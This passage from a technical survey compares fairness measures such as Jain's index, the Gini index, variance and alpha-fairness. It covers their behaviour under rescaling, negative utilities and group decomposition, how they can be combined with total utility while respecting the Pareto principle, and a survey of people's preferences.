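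*FairStream* (2024), a benchmark for programs that learn to stream video over a shared connection, applies the index F to a moving average of each client's quality.

### Costs, benefits and negative utilities

Suppose a network loses 10 per cent of one user's messages and 20 per cent of another's. The failure rates (0.1, 0.2) have a G of 0.167 and a J of 0.900. The success rates (0.9, 0.8) describe the same facts but have a G of 0.029 and a J of 0.997. The variance is 0.0025 and the absolute Gini is 0.025 for both sets of rates, because subtracting each rate from 1 doesn't change the size of the gap between them.

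The two descriptions can even rank networks in opposite orders. Compare the first network with a second whose failure rates are 0.3 and 0.5:

| Network | G of failures | G of successes | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.029 | 0.0025 |
| Failure rates 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.0100 |

Measured by G, the second network is fairer in failures and the first is fairer in successes. Variance ranks the networks the same way in both cases, but its ranking can change when one quantity is the reciprocal of the other, as when an analyst replaces waiting times with the number of jobs served per hour.

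Negative utilities, such as losses, distort the relative indices more visibly. The vector (−2, 1, 4) has a mean of 1 and pairwise gaps of 3, 3 and 6, so G is 24/18 = 1.33, above its maximum of 1 for non-negative utilities. J is 9/63 = 0.143, below its minimum of 1/3 for three agents with non-negative utilities, so it no longer describes a fraction of the group. If the mean is zero, as in (−3, 0, 3), G is undefined and J is 0. If the mean is negative, G is negative too.

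For non-negative vectors, Jain, Chiu and Hawe proved in 1984 that giving every user the same extra amount never lowers J. This can fail when some values are negative. Adding 1 to everyone in (−4, −1, 2) gives (−3, 0, 3) and lowers J from 0.143 to 0, while the variance of both vectors is 6. An analyst can add a constant to make every utility positive before computing G or J, but the result then depends on the constant chosen.

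### Copies and small groups

A natural requirement is that merging two identical groups gives a group as unequal as each was alone. Variance, J and G meet this requirement, called *replication invariance*, because all three average over agents or pairs of agents. The sum of squared distances from the mean does not meet it, since it doubles from 14 to 28 when every agent in (1, 2, 6) is duplicated.

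The range of J and G still depends on the size of the group. J has a minimum of 1/n, and G correspondingly has a maximum of 1 − 1/n, which it reaches when one agent holds everything:

| Agents | Lowest J | Highest G |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Multiplying G by n/(n − 1) gives a score of 1 when one agent holds everything, whatever the group size. This corrected index is Gini's original ratio, and it equals 0.556 for (1, 2, 6). The matching correction for J is (nJ − 1)/(n − 1), which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.488 for the same values.

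The correction breaks replication invariance. Corrected G is 1 for (0, 9) but 0.667 for (0, 0, 9, 9), which is two copies of the first vector. No index can satisfy both replication invariance and the transfer principle while equalling 1 for full concentration at every group size. Such an index would equal 1 for (0, 9), and therefore for (0, 0, 9, 9), and it would also equal 1 for (0, 0, 0, 18). But a transfer from one well-off agent to the other turns (0, 0, 9, 9) into (0, 0, 0, 18), so the transfer principle requires the latter to have a higher score.

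Which property matters more depends on the comparison. The correction helps when comparing how close teams of different sizes are to their greatest possible inequality, or when a few agents are a random sample from a larger population. For example, if a population's utilities follow an exponential distribution, G is 0.5, but samples of two have an average G of 0.25. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) = 2 brings that average back to 0.5. When the vector lists every agent and groups merge or split, the uncorrected index is safer.

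Unlike copying every agent, adding agents with zero utility lowers J and raises G. If a fourth agent with zero utility joins (1, 2, 6), J drops from 0.659 to 0.494 and G rises from 0.370 to 0.528. An operator who includes idle connections in the vector will therefore report a less fair network than one who leaves them out, even if the idle users wanted nothing.

### Unequal claims

Idle users are one example of agents with different claims. Jain, Chiu and Hawe divide each agent's share by its claim, which can reverse which division counts as fairer. In their example, consumer A pays twice as much as consumer B for a shared resource, so A's share is halved before J is calculated. An equal split then gives (0.25, 0.5) and a J of 0.9, while giving A two-thirds makes both ratios 1/3 and J equal to 1. Without the adjustment, J is 1 for the equal split and 0.9 for the other.

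When the claim is a demand, each ratio is the fraction of a user's request that the user obtains. Fossati, Moretti and Secci (2017), in *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations*, point out that J is then always highest when resources are divided in proportion to requests. In their example, three users ask for 3, 13 and 2 units when 10 are available. Proportional division gives them 1.67, 7.22 and 1.11 units, and J is 1. Proportional division also rewards exaggeration, since the second user's share would rise to 8.39 if it asked for 26 units instead of 13.

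Fossati and colleagues propose a different measure of satisfaction for users who know each other's demands. A user's minimum is what would remain if all the others got their full demands, and its maximum is its demand or the whole resource, whichever is smaller. Satisfaction is the user's share minus its minimum, divided by the difference between its maximum and minimum. The second user is sure of 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 units and can get at most 10, so with 5 units its satisfaction is 0, although 0.38 of its demand is met. Fossati and colleagues' allocation rule gives every user the same satisfaction, which is 0.5 here, with shares of (1.5, 7.5, 1).

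| Allocation | J of amounts | J of fractions of demand | J of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small requests met first: (3, 5, 2) | 0.877 | 0.882 | 0.667 |
| Proportional: (1.67, 7.22, 1.11) | 0.593 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Equal satisfaction: (1.5, 7.5, 1) | 0.560 | 0.995 | 1 |

Each allocation ranks first in one column. Which one ranks first depends entirely on what the analyst divides by and where each user's zero point is, not on the index. Fossati and colleagues accept that meeting small requests first can be preferable when demands are very unequal and the weaker users need protection.

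An agent's claim can also be its contribution. *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that supply data to a network and receive computing quotas in return. It calculates J and G from each agent's quota per unit of data value. For an agent that has contributed nothing, this would mean dividing by zero, so the paper sets the ratio to 0. As a result, if a tenth of the agents contribute nothing and all the others receive the same rate, J is 0.9 and G is 0.1, although nobody has received less than their contribution earned. Excluding those agents would avoid the problem, but it would also leave open whether they deserve a minimum.

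### Inequality within and between groups

Agents often belong to teams, regions or types of user, and a designer may want to know how much of the inequality lies within these groups. Variance is exactly the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part. The within-group part is the average of the groups' variances, weighted by group size, and the between-group part is the variance that would remain if every agent had its group's mean.

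For G, the between-group part is likewise the value G would have if every agent had its group's mean utility. The within-group part is the sum of the groups' own G values, each multiplied by the group's share of the agents and by its share of total utility. The two parts add up to G only if the groups' ranges of utility don't overlap.

| Groups in (1, 2, 6) | Index | Within | Between | Overlap | Total |
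|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {6} | Variance | 0.17 | 4.50 | none | 4.67 |
| {1, 2} and {6} | G | 0.037 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.370 |
| {1, 6} and {2} | Variance | 4.17 | 0.50 | none | 4.67 |
| {1, 6} and {2} | G | 0.185 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.370 |

In the second grouping, the agent with 2 falls between the two members of the other group. Its gaps to them are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Comparing the group means captures only 4 − 1 = 3 of this, because the agent with 1 offsets part of the lead of the agent with 6. The remaining 2 is the overlap, which reflects how far the groups intermingle and cannot be attributed to either group alone.

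J does not split into within-group and between-group parts either, but 1/J − 1 does, since it equals the squared CV. For the groups {1, 2} and {6}, the within-group part is 0.019 and the between-group part is 0.500, which add up to 0.519. The economist Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1980 that, among indices that do not depend on the unit, only one family divides exactly in this way. That family includes half the squared CV but not G.

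The overlap can mislead a designer who manages groups separately. Suppose one team has utilities of (2, 7, 13) and another has (4, 5). The first team changes its internal division to (1, 10, 11), which has the same total, and its own G falls from 0.333 to 0.303. Although the second team changes nothing, G for all five agents rises from 0.323 to 0.335, because the agent that dropped from 2 to 1 has fallen further behind the second team, whose members rank between it and its own teammates. The variance of the first team is 20.2 before and after, and the variance of all five agents stays at 14.2. If the teams' means and sizes stay fixed, a change inside one team can raise the overall variance only if it raises that team's own variance.

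## Combining an inequality index with total utility

An inequality index gives a perfect score when all agents are equally badly off, so a program that only minimised the Gini index (G) or maximised Jain's index (J) could discard resources until every agent had as little as the worst-off. Designers therefore combine the index with total utility, but some combinations still favour discarding resources.

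### The levelling-down objection

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991) discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent can give a large benefit to one child or a smaller benefit to a second child who is worse off. A utilitarian looks only at the sum of benefits and helps the first child, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second.

One explanation of the urgency is that inequality is bad in itself, but this explanation is open to the levelling-down objection. Parfit offered a different explanation, the *priority view*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of what others have. The priority view also favours the second child, but it does not imply that levelling down is good in any way.

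Moderate egalitarians reply that levelling down is still worse all things considered, but Parfit (2012) did not accept this as a full answer. He thought a moral theory could be right about which outcome is better overall and still be implausible about what makes it better.

The levelling down objection seems to rest on a principle that philosophers call the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. Larry Temkin questions this principle in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, arguing that it also conflicts with the value of freedom, rights, autonomy, virtue and desert. Anyone who thinks it is bad when a criminal prospers undeservedly, even if nobody suffers from it, rejects the Slogan. Marc Ramsay defends it, arguing that the value of freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue can be explained by how they affect people, but the value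 of equality of outcome cannot.

Moderate egalitarians and Parfit agree that levelling down makes things worse overall. A combined objective that suits both should therefore satisfy the Pareto principle, meaning that it rises whenever some agents gain and none loses.

### Subtracting the variance

*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, describes weighted averages of efficiency and fairness as the simplest way to balance the two. Kumar and Yeoh maximise (1 − β)S + βF, where S is total utility, F is a fairness score that rises with equality, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. If F is minus the variance, dividing the objective by 1 − β gives

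S − λ × variance, with λ = β/(1 − β).

Equal weights (β = ½) make λ equal to 1, so the objective is the total minus the variance. Suppose four agents have 2 units each, and one of them then gets 8 more. The total rises from 8 to 16 and the variance from 0 to 12, so the objective falls from 8 to 4, although no agent has lost anything.

A small gain by agent j raises S at the rate 1 and the variance at the rate 2(x_j − μ)/n, where μ is the mean and n the number of agents. The objective therefore does not fall as long as

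x_j − μ ≤ n/(2λ).

With four agents and λ = 1, the objective falls when an agent already more than 2 units above the mean gains utility. In the example, the fourth agent reaches this threshold at 4.67 units, where the objective peaks at 9.33. If the gain comes as a single indivisible windfall worth more than 5.33 units, a program maximising this objective would discard it rather than give it to the agent.

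The ranking also depends on the unit. If the numbers are trips and we count them in tens, the vectors become (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1). The objective now rises from 0.8 to 1.48, because the total has shrunk tenfold and the variance a hundredfold. Duplicating every agent in the original vectors also reverses the ranking. The total doubles while the variance stays the same, so the objective rises from 16 to 20. Because the total grows with the number of agents and the variance does not, a weight λ that suits a pilot project with ten drivers will be too weak for a city.

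A designer can avoid the problem with units by subtracting the standard deviation σ instead of the variance. A gain by agent j changes σ at the rate (x_j − μ)/(nσ), and no agent can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. The objective S − λσ therefore respects the Pareto principle for every vector if λ is at most n/√(n − 1), which is about 2.31 for four agents. With λ = 1, moving from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 10) raises S − σ from 8 to about 12.5.

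### Adding a score between 0 and 1

Unlike the variance, J and G are bounded, but S is not, so a weighted sum of S and either index has the opposite weakness, which is that S can outweigh the index. Suppose 100 drivers share about 2,000 trips and the objective is S + J. Giving each driver 20 trips scores 2,000 + 1 = 2,001. Giving one driver all the trips lowers J to 0.01, but if this arrangement produces one extra trip, it scores 2,001.01, which is higher. This happens because going from complete concentration to perfect equality raises J by only 0.99, while one extra trip raises S by 1.

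Raising the weight on J does not solve this, because an extra unit of utility changes J less as utilities grow. In (1, 2, 6), extra utility for the third agent lowers J at a rate of 0.046 per unit, so S + λJ respects the Pareto principle there only if λ is at most 21.6. In (10, 20, 60), the rate is a tenth of that and the limit is 216. If utilities accumulate over time, a fixed weight of 30 penalises harmless gains at the start and later hardly affects the choice.

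Some designers put both parts on the same scale by dividing S by the largest total available. If that total is 9, the objective is S/9 − G. For (1, 1, 1) it is 0.333. For (1, 1, 2) the total is 4 and G is 0.167, so the objective is 0.278, and the Pareto improvement still lowers it.

A gain by the best-off agent raises the Gini index G at the rate ((n − 1)/n − G)/S, where n is the number of agents and S is their total utility. In the objective S − λG, the penalty therefore cannot outweigh the gain as long as λ is at most S × n/(n − 1). This limit rises with S, which suggests making the weight on G proportional to S. The objective then becomes S(1 − λG), where λ is now the constant of proportionality.

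### The mean times 1 − G

The economist Amartya Sen proposed the version with λ = 1 in the 1970s, as a measure of social welfare:

W = μ(1 − G).

Dividing S(1 − G) by the number of agents n gives Sen's welfare measure W = μ(1 − G), where S is total utility, μ is mean utility and G is the Gini index. The two measures therefore rank allocations among a fixed group of agents identically. Sen defended W largely because it is easy to interpret, as average income reduced to account for inequality. For the allocation (1, 2, 6), μ is 3 and G is 10/27, so W is 17/9, or about 1.89. An equal split of 17/9 units each would have the same W.

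*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives another way to calculate W. If two people are drawn at random, and the same person can be drawn twice, W is the average of the smaller of their two incomes over all possible draws.

The smaller of two utilities a and b equals their average minus half the gap between them, (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. Averaged over all n² pairs, including each agent paired with itself, the first part is μ. The average gap is 2μG by the definition of G, so the second part is μG. The average smaller utility is therefore μ − μG = μ(1 − G). For (1, 2, 6), the smaller utility is 1 in five of the nine pairs, 2 in three and 6 in one. These add up to 17, and dividing by 9 gives 1.89.

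This form makes the Pareto principle easy to check. When an agent gains, the smaller utility in each pair never falls, and it rises in the pair that matches the agent with itself, so W rises. In the example with four agents, going from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 10) raises W from 2 to 2.5.

The gain is only 0.5 for 8 extra units because the best-off agent's utility is the smaller one in just one of the sixteen pairs, while the worst-off agent's is the smaller one in seven. In a group of n agents, a unit for the worst-off counts 2n − 1 times as much as a unit for the best-off. With 100 agents that ratio is 199, regardless of how far ahead the best-off agent is.

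### Other weights for the ranks

W is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with weights that depend on each agent's rank. In a group of three, the weights are 5/9 for the worst-off, 3/9 for the middle agent and 1/9 for the best-off. Kumar and Yeoh define the general case, the *generalised Gini function*, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and takes their weighted sum. The weights add up to 1 and never increase from one rank to the next.

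The Pareto principle holds if every weight is positive. Transfers from a better-off agent to a worse-off one raise the score if the weights strictly decrease from the worst-off agent to the best-off. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst-off agent ignores everyone else.

| Weights, worst-off first | Where they come from | (1, 2, 6) | (0, 4, 5) | (1, 2, 9) | (2, 2, 5) |
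|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | mean | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | μ(1 − G) | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.22 | 2.33 |
| 19/27, 7/27, 1/27 | extended Gini, η = 3 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 2.11 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | μ(1 − corrected G) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | worst-off agent only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The fourth row comes from a common variation. In the AI Economist, a 2020 project in which researchers at Salesforce trained a program to set taxes in a simulated economy, the objective was productivity times equality. Equality was 1 minus G with the small-group correction, so in the notation used here the product is

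S(1 − nG/(n − 1)).

With the correction, the weight on the agent at rank i in this product is 2(n − i)/(n − 1), which is zero for the best-off agent. The product is therefore 4 for both (1, 2, 6) and (1, 2, 600). With two agents, it is twice the poorer agent's utility.

The factor n/(n − 1) is also the largest that the Pareto principle permits. In S(1 − λG), the best-off agent's weight is 1 − λ(n − 1)/n, which is zero at λ = n/(n − 1) and negative for any larger λ. The AI Economist's product therefore never falls after a Pareto improvement, but it can stay the same. This may be tolerable in a tax problem, because the best-off agent's income still matters through the taxes redistributed to others. In a problem without redistribution, maximising the product provides no reason to give the best-off agent something that nobody else can use.

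### The total times a power of Jain's index

Multiplying S by J seems to be the natural counterpart of S(1 − G) for Jain's index. A designer who wants more or less emphasis on equality can raise J to a power λ, giving the objective S × J^λ. As with S(1 − G), multiplying every utility by the same positive factor multiplies this objective by that factor, so a change of unit cannot alter a ranking. But it respects the Pareto principle only in small groups or with a small λ.

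Write Q for the sum of squared utilities, so that J = S²/(nQ). Taking logarithms turns the product into (1 + 2λ) ln S − λ ln Q − λ ln n. A gain by agent j changes this at the rate

(1 + 2λ)/S − 2λx_j/Q,

which is at least zero when x_j S/Q is at most 1 + 1/(2λ). The question is how large x_j S/Q can become. For a given total among the other n − 1 agents, Q is smallest when they share equally, so the worst case has them all at the same level, say 1, and agent j at some level t. The ratio is then t(t + n − 1)/(t² + n − 1). It is largest at t = 1 + √n, where it equals (1 + √n)/2. The condition becomes (1 + √n)/2 ≤ 1 + 1/(2λ), or

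λ ≤ 1/(√n − 1).

The plain product S × J, with λ = 1, therefore respects the Pareto principle for up to four agents but can violate it for five or more. Suppose eight of nine agents have 1 unit each and the ninth rises from 4 to 5. The total rises from 12 to 13, but J drops from 0.667 to 0.569, so S × J falls from 8 to 7.4. The product falls throughout the ninth agent's rise from 1.7 to 14.3 units. It is 9 when all nine agents have 1 unit, and once it has fallen below 9, it does not exceed 9 again until the ninth agent has about 53 units.

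The limit on λ tightens as the group grows, and the deduction for inequality almost disappears. The table shows how much of the total remains after this deduction when one agent holds everything.

| Agents | Largest λ | What S × J^λ keeps of the total | What S(1 − G) keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.111 | 60% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 91% | 0.01% |

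Among 100 agents, a Pareto-respecting product of this kind ranks 100 units held by one agent as equal to 60 units shared evenly. Among 10,000 agents, using it is nearly the same as maximising the total. A designer who wants a strong preference for equality in a large group therefore has to give up either J or the Pareto principle, whereas S(1 − G) provides that preference and satisfies the principle.

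### Which fairness measures can respect the Pareto principle

J belongs to the family of measures that Lan and colleagues derived from axioms (its parameter β is unrelated to the weight that Kumar and Yeoh use). Building on that work, Joe-Wong and colleagues state that for positive β such a measure, multiplied by a power of the total, S^r, respects the Pareto principle if and only if

|r| ≥ |(1 − β)/β|.

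The absolute values are needed because the measures are negative for β above 1, where a more negative r means more emphasis on efficiency.

Sufficiency follows from rearranging the formula. The measure raises each agent's share of the total to the power 1 − β, adds up the results, and raises the sum to the power 1/β. Taking S out of the shares leaves a function of the utilities multiplied by S^(r − (1 − β)/β). At β = ½, for example, the score is (Σ√x_i)² × S^(r − 1). The first factor rises whenever any agent gains. The second equals 1 when r = 1 and also rises when r is larger.

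With a smaller r, the second factor falls as the total grows, and in a large enough group this fall can outweigh the growth in the total. At β = ½ and r = 0, a group of eight agents with utility 1 and a ninth with utility 4 has a score of 8.33. Raising the ninth agent's utility to 5 lowers the score to 8.06.

J corresponds to β = −1, which is outside the range of this condition. The same rearrangement gives S^(r + 2)/Q. When an agent gains, S^(r + 2) and Q both rise, so the numerator and denominator have opposing effects for every r. Since S^r × J ranks allocations as S × J^(1/r) does, the requirement for neither to fall when an agent gains is r ≥ √n − 1, which grows with the number of agents.

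Putting β = −1 into the condition for positive β would give r ≥ 2, which is sufficient only for groups of up to nine agents. For example, if fifteen of sixteen agents have a utility of 1 and the last agent's utility rises from 5 to 6, the expression for r = 2 falls from 4,000 to 3,813.

### α-fairness

The best-known members of the family that do respect the Pareto principle are the *α-fair* functions, which Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand introduced in 2000 to control congestion in computer networks. They add up a transformed utility for each agent:

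Σ x_i^(1−α)/(1 − α), or Σ ln x_i when α = 1.

At α = 0 the function is total utility. At α = 1 it ranks allocations as the product of utilities does, and as α grows without limit its ranking comes to depend only on the worst-off agent. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) notes that an allocation which maximises the function is always Pareto efficient. This holds because each term depends only on its own agent's utility and rises with it. Because each further unit of an agent's utility adds less than the one before, the function also expresses the priority view, with α setting how much priority the worse-off get.

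Designers still use α-fairness widely. For instance, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) makes it the shared goal of agents that learn by trial and error.

The parameter α sets an exact rate of exchange between agents. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) points out that when a worse-off agent i gains a small amount, a better-off agent j can lose (x_j/x_i)^α times as much before welfare falls. In (1, 2, 6), a small gain for the first agent justifies a loss for the third that is 2.4 times as large at α = ½, 6 times as large at α = 1 and 36 times as large at α = 2. Under μ(1 − G), the rate between the worst-off and best-off of three agents is always 5, whether the best-off has 6 units or 600.

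α-fairness has critics all the same. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) repeats the general complaint that people rarely know in advance which α suits an application. The *Operational Research* survey prefers, on this point, rules that give special priority to everyone within some distance Δ of the worst-off, because a manager may be able to say what Δ should be. The exchange rate partly answers the complaint, since a manager can at least be asked about particular pairs of agents.

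For α of 1 or more, one agent with nothing makes the score minus infinity, so (0, 4, 5) scores the same as (0, 0.1, 0.1). Bargaining theory gives reasons for choosing α = 1, but the product in that theory uses each agent's gain over its starting point. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* warns that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome.

α-fairness looks like a single sum with no inequality index in it, but the sum splits into two factors. For α other than 1,

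Σ x_i^(1−α)/(1 − α) = [Σ (x_i/S)^(1−α)] × S^(1−α)/(1 − α).

The factor in square brackets depends only on the agents' shares, and the other factor depends only on the total. At α = 2, the score of (1, 2, 6) is −15/9 ≈ −1.67, where 15 measures the inequality of the shares and 9 is the total. If the third agent's utility rises to 9, the inequality factor worsens from 15 to 19.3, but the total rises from 9 to 12, so the score improves slightly to −19.3/12 ≈ −1.61.

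In the family of Lan and colleagues, α-fairness is the case where β = α and r = (1 − β)/β. This value of r is the limit in the Pareto condition, so for each type of fairness, α-fairness puts as much emphasis on equality as the Pareto principle allows for groups of every size. Because α sets both the type of fairness and the emphasis on efficiency, a designer cannot change either alone.

The abstract of *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009), an early version of Lan and colleagues' paper, presents the theory as an interpretation of the common claim that a larger α is fairer. Lan remarks that it is unclear what it means to call α = 3 fairer than α = 2. Joe-Wong and colleagues cite a result that total traffic in a network sometimes rises with α, so greater emphasis on fairness need not reduce efficiency.

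The factorisation also bears on the levelling-down objection. Lowering (1, 2, 6) to (1, 1, 1) improves the inequality factor at α = 2 from 15 to 9, but the score drops from −1.67 to −3. An egalitarian could describe this as a gain in one respect that is outweighed by a loss in another. Someone who holds Parfit's priority view can use the same formula but sees no such gain. So two people can rank all allocations the same way and still disagree about whether levelling down is good "in one respect", because that depends on their reasons for the objective.

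### Why no sum of individual terms ranks as G does

α-fairness gives every agent its own term. It would be convenient if some such sum also reproduced the rankings of G, since a program could then work with separate terms instead of sorting the agents. For a fixed number of agents and a fixed total, the variance and J allow this, because both rank allocations by the sum of the squared utilities. Newbery (1970), in *A theorem on the measurement of inequality*, showed that G does not allow it.

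For example, the vectors (1, 2, 6) and (0, 4, 5) have the same total and the same G. A fourth agent then joins and gets the same amount in both cases.

| Fourth agent has | G with (1, 2, 6) | G with (0, 4, 5) | More equal by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.386 | (1, 2, 6) |
| 4 | 0.327 | 0.288 | (0, 4, 5) |

In any sum of individual terms, the fourth agent adds the same amount to both totals, so it cannot change which total is larger. Under G, the fourth agent does change the ranking, so no such sum can rank these vectors as G does, even if each agent has a different function.

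The example raises the question of whether an agent unaffected by a decision should be able to influence it. Someone who holds the priority view will say no, since only the sizes of the benefits and how well off the recipients are matter. Someone who cares about how agents stand relative to one another has a reason to say yes. If the fourth agent has 4 units, two agents in (1, 2, 6) have less than it does, but only one in (0, 4, 5) does.

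According to a review, *Social welfare and the Gini coefficient revisited* (1985) extends Newbery's negative result, then reverses it by letting each person's utility depend partly on their position in the distribution. Yitzhaki's measure of satisfaction, whose average is μ(1 − G), also depends on what others have.

### How people weigh efficiency against fairness

Each of these objectives has at least one number that the designer must choose. Joe-Wong and colleagues tried to estimate such numbers from people's preferences, using an online survey in January and February 2012 about a data centre serving two clients. They received 143 responses, of which 110 were complete. The respondents were mainly faculty, students and staff in electrical engineering and computer science at Princeton and George Washington universities.

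Each of the six questions offered five ways of dividing the centre's resources, and respondents ranked them from best to worst. In one question, the centre had 108 processors and 180 terabytes of storage. Each job for client A needed 1 processor and 4 terabytes, and each job for client B needed 3 processors and 1 terabyte. Most questions gave the number of jobs each client would complete, while others gave the amount of capacity that would go unused. The survey did not disclose its purpose, which was to measure the trade-off between fairness and efficiency.

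Most respondents ranked the options in the same order, which did not change when the researchers scaled the quantities up or described them as unused capacity. The option that left client B with no jobs came last, even though another option completed fewer jobs in total. This supports two features of Lan and colleagues' family of fairness measures, that scale does not affect fairness and that leaving an agent with nothing is especially bad.

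The researchers then computed the fairness and efficiency that each person's ranking favoured, measuring fairness by the difference between the two clients' numbers of jobs. Respondents split into two groups of about equal size, one putting more emphasis on efficiency and the other on fairness, with 52 people in each for the first question. The split was much the same in every question, which suggests that averaging everyone's preferred weight would produce a compromise that suits few of them.

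The researchers had less success turning the rankings into parameters, because no pair of values for β and r fitted everybody. When they took each client's number of jobs as its utility, the best pair for the efficiency group matched 50 per cent of that group. The best pair for the fairness group, which was different, matched 60 per cent.

They also tried each client's *dominant share*, its share of whichever resource it uses most heavily, but none of the parameter values they tested fitted the fairness group. Its members preferred giving each client the same number of jobs to an option that was both more efficient and more equal in dominant shares. The group was evidently judging equality by jobs, so the choice of what to equalise mattered more than the parameters.

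For the fairness group, with β above 1, most of the values that fitted violate the Pareto principle. This does not show that its members would reject a gain that harmed nobody, because each question had only five options and many functions produce the same ranking of them. The researchers presented the survey as a demonstration of a method, not as a source of parameter values, and a sample of engineers at two universities could not support more than that.

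## Finding the best allocation in a single decision

Suppose a designer splits one unit of a resource between two agents. The first agent gets 4t units of utility from its share t, and the second gets 1 − t units from the rest. Total utility S is then 1 + 3t, which is highest at t = 1, when the first agent gets the whole resource and the total is 4. The utilities are equal at t = 0.2, when each agent has 0.8 and the total is 1.6. The Pareto principle cannot rank these splits, because one agent can gain only if the other loses, so the choice depends on how the objective combines the total with inequality.

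| Objective | Best t | Utilities | Total | J | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S − variance | 0.44 | (1.76, 0.56) | 2.32 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| S − variance, in units ten times smaller | 0.224 | (0.90, 0.78) | 1.67 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| S(1 − λG), λ below 1.2 | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S(1 − λG), λ above 1.2 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| S × J | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

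(The table gives all utilities and totals in the original unit.)

For two agents, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between them, and the gap is 5t − 1 once t exceeds 0.2. Raising t increases the total at a constant rate of 3 and the variance at 2.5 times the gap. The best allocation is where these rates are equal, at a gap of 1.2 and t = 0.44. In units ten times smaller, the best gap is 1.2 of the new units, or 0.12 of the old ones, which gives t = 0.224. In units ten times larger, the best gap would be 12 old units, but the largest possible gap is 4, so the first agent would get everything.

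With the Gini index, the penalty grows linearly with the gap between the agents. For two agents S × G is half the gap, so S(1 − λG) equals S − λ × gap/2. Beyond t = 0.2 this score changes at a rate of 3 − 2.5λ, so the best choice is t = 1 when λ is below 1.2 and t = 0.2 when λ is above 1.2. At exactly 1.2, every split from t = 0.2 to t = 1 scores 1.6. No value of λ makes a compromise such as t = 0.5 uniquely best. Sen's version, with λ = 1, leaves the second agent with nothing, because it gives a unit for the poorer agent only three times the weight of a unit for the richer, while the first agent is four times as productive.

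The product S × J rises from 1.6 at equality to 2 at t = 1 with no peak in between, so it is highest at t = 1. It rises at first because a small gap hardly lowers J. It is almost flat around t = 0.45, where J falls fastest relative to the growth in S, and then climbs again because S keeps growing while J cannot drop below 0.5 for two agents. Squaring J moves the best split to t = 0.26.

### Limits instead of weights

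A designer can also avoid weights by maximising total utility subject to a minimum J or a maximum G. In the splitting problem, a minimum J of 0.8 lets the first agent have at most three times as much as the second. The best split is then t = 3/7, with utilities of 1.71 and 0.57. A maximum G of 0.25 gives the same answer. Varying the limit can produce every split between t = 0.2 and t = 1, including those that maximising S(1 − λG) never selects. Limits on J and G also stay the same if the unit of utility changes, whereas a designer would have to convert a limit on the variance.

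Whether an optimisation problem is easy or hard depends mainly on *convexity*. A set of allocations is convex if every weighted average of two feasible utility vectors is also feasible. An objective is concave if the score of a weighted average is never below the same weighted average of the scores. When the set is convex and the objective is concave, any allocation that beats its near neighbours is the best overall, so a program cannot get stuck at a poor solution. If the feasible set is convex, each index has a form that standard solvers can handle.

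- **Variance.** The variance is a convex quadratic function, so S − λ × variance is concave. A ceiling on the variance also keeps the feasible set convex.
- **Gini index.** A ceiling g on G requires the gaps, added up over all pairs, to be at most n × g × S. The program introduces a variable d for each pair and requires d to be at least x_i − x_j and at least x_j − x_i. It then limits the sum of these variables. Every condition is linear, at the cost of n(n − 1)/2 extra variables.
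- **Jain's index.** A floor J₀ on J requires the square root of the sum of squared utilities to be at most S/√(nJ₀). That square root is the length of the utility vector. The condition keeps the vector within a fixed angle of the line on which all utilities are equal, about 27 degrees for J₀ = 0.8. The allowed vectors form what mathematicians call a second-order cone.

Adding J to the objective is harder than limiting it. The doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient and Fair Radio Resource Allocation Schemes for Interference-Limited Cellular Networks* (Bin Sediq, 2013) proves that a weighted sum of total utility and a scale-independent fairness index is concave only if the index is constant. To see why, suppose such an index F were concave, and mix an allocation x half and half with a tiny multiple of another allocation y. The mixture must score at least the average of F(x) and F(y), since shrinking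 y does not change its score. But as the multiple shrinks, the mixture approaches half of x, which scores F(x). So F(x) is at least F(y), and exchanging the two allocations shows the reverse. The result covers G as well as J. It does not apply to S(1 − λG), because S × G depends on scale.

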